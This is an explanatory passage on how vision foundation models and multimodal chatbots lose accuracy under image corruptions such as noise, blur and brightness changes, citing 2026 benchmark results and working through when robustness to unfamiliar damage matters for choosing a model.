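CLIP's accuracy at severity 5 was about 25% without adaptation, so web-scale training does not guarantee a good score. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* that ordinary edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes noticeably altered the internal representations of six models from OpenAI and Meta, and could lower classification accuracy.

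Large models also lose accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained simple classifiers on the features of 15 large models. With a mid-sized DINOv3, accuracy was 98.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 95.6% with the contrast corruption, 88.4% with speckle noise and 87.5% with motion blur. They also tested severities 1, 3 and 5 and found that the stronger the corruption, the more a classifier could gain by using features from an earlier layer. A score for DINOv3 therefore depends partly on where in the network the classifier takes its input.

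### Multimodal models

Multimodal models, such as the chatbots that accept pictures, answer questions in words. Their scores can hide visual failures, because a model can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, therefore also test each model with no image. They divide the drop in accuracy under a corruption by the accuracy that the image adds:

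$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{corrupted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy with no image}}$$

At 100%, the corrupted image is no more useful than no image. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level reasoning, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with images and about 24% without. Even a corruption that erased every picture would lower its score by only about 7 points, so the small drop could be mistaken for robustness.

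Saxena and colleagues tested 11 models with 42 corruptions, each at three severities, and seven simple changes such as turning the picture upside down. On MMBench, a more visual test, mild glass blur lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6, so severity labels are not comparable between corruptions, as with ordinary classifiers. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from changes such as resampling and elastic distortion.

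Severity 5 corruption can look mild on a question-answering test. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that severity 5 noise lowered accuracy on a set of questions about photographs from 61.9% to 57.4% for LLaVA, an open model with a CLIP image encoder. For a version trained to clean up its internal image features, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60.4%.

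Larger and newer models also lose accuracy under strong noise:

- *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested GLM-5.3 with an added image encoder on MMMU-Pro. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 had no clear effect, but noise of 1.00 lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 41.3%. In a smaller trial, noise of 0.25 and 0.50 cost 5.6 and 9.4 points. The severity 5 setting in ImageNet-C is 0.38, which falls between these two if the scale is the same.
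- *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Strong image noise, on the paper's own severity scale, cost the six proprietary models 11.6 points on average and the eight open models 11.3. The proprietary models were more accurate on clean inputs, but no more robust to noise.

In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), one model's accuracy rose from 56.8% to 60.5% as overexposure increased from severity 1 to 3. The added overexposure is unlikely to have helped, so a gap of two or three points between models on such tests may also mean little.

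### Whether familiarity matters in use

Someone who only needs a working classifier may not care why it handles blur well. If a delivery company's cameras produce blurred and grainy pictures, a model trained on millions of similar pictures is a good choice, and those corruptions are the right ones to test it on, even though they are not out-of-distribution for the model.

It matters when the system may meet damage that nobody anticipated, such as a sensor fault that scrambles part of the image. Suppose model M is 92% accurate on familiar corruptions and 50% on unfamiliar ones, while model N scores 88% and 70%. If a share $q$ of the damaged images has unfamiliar damage, M is better as long as

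$$92 - 42q > 88 - 18q$$

which means $q$ below 1/6, or about 17%. A company that expects almost only blur and noise should choose M, even though N generalizes better. If a mistake on an unfamiliar image would be much more costly, N could be the better choice at a far lower share.

A new model trained on more web images may score better on ImageNet-C because it has already seen similar corruptions, which makes it harder for researchers to credit the improvement to its training method.
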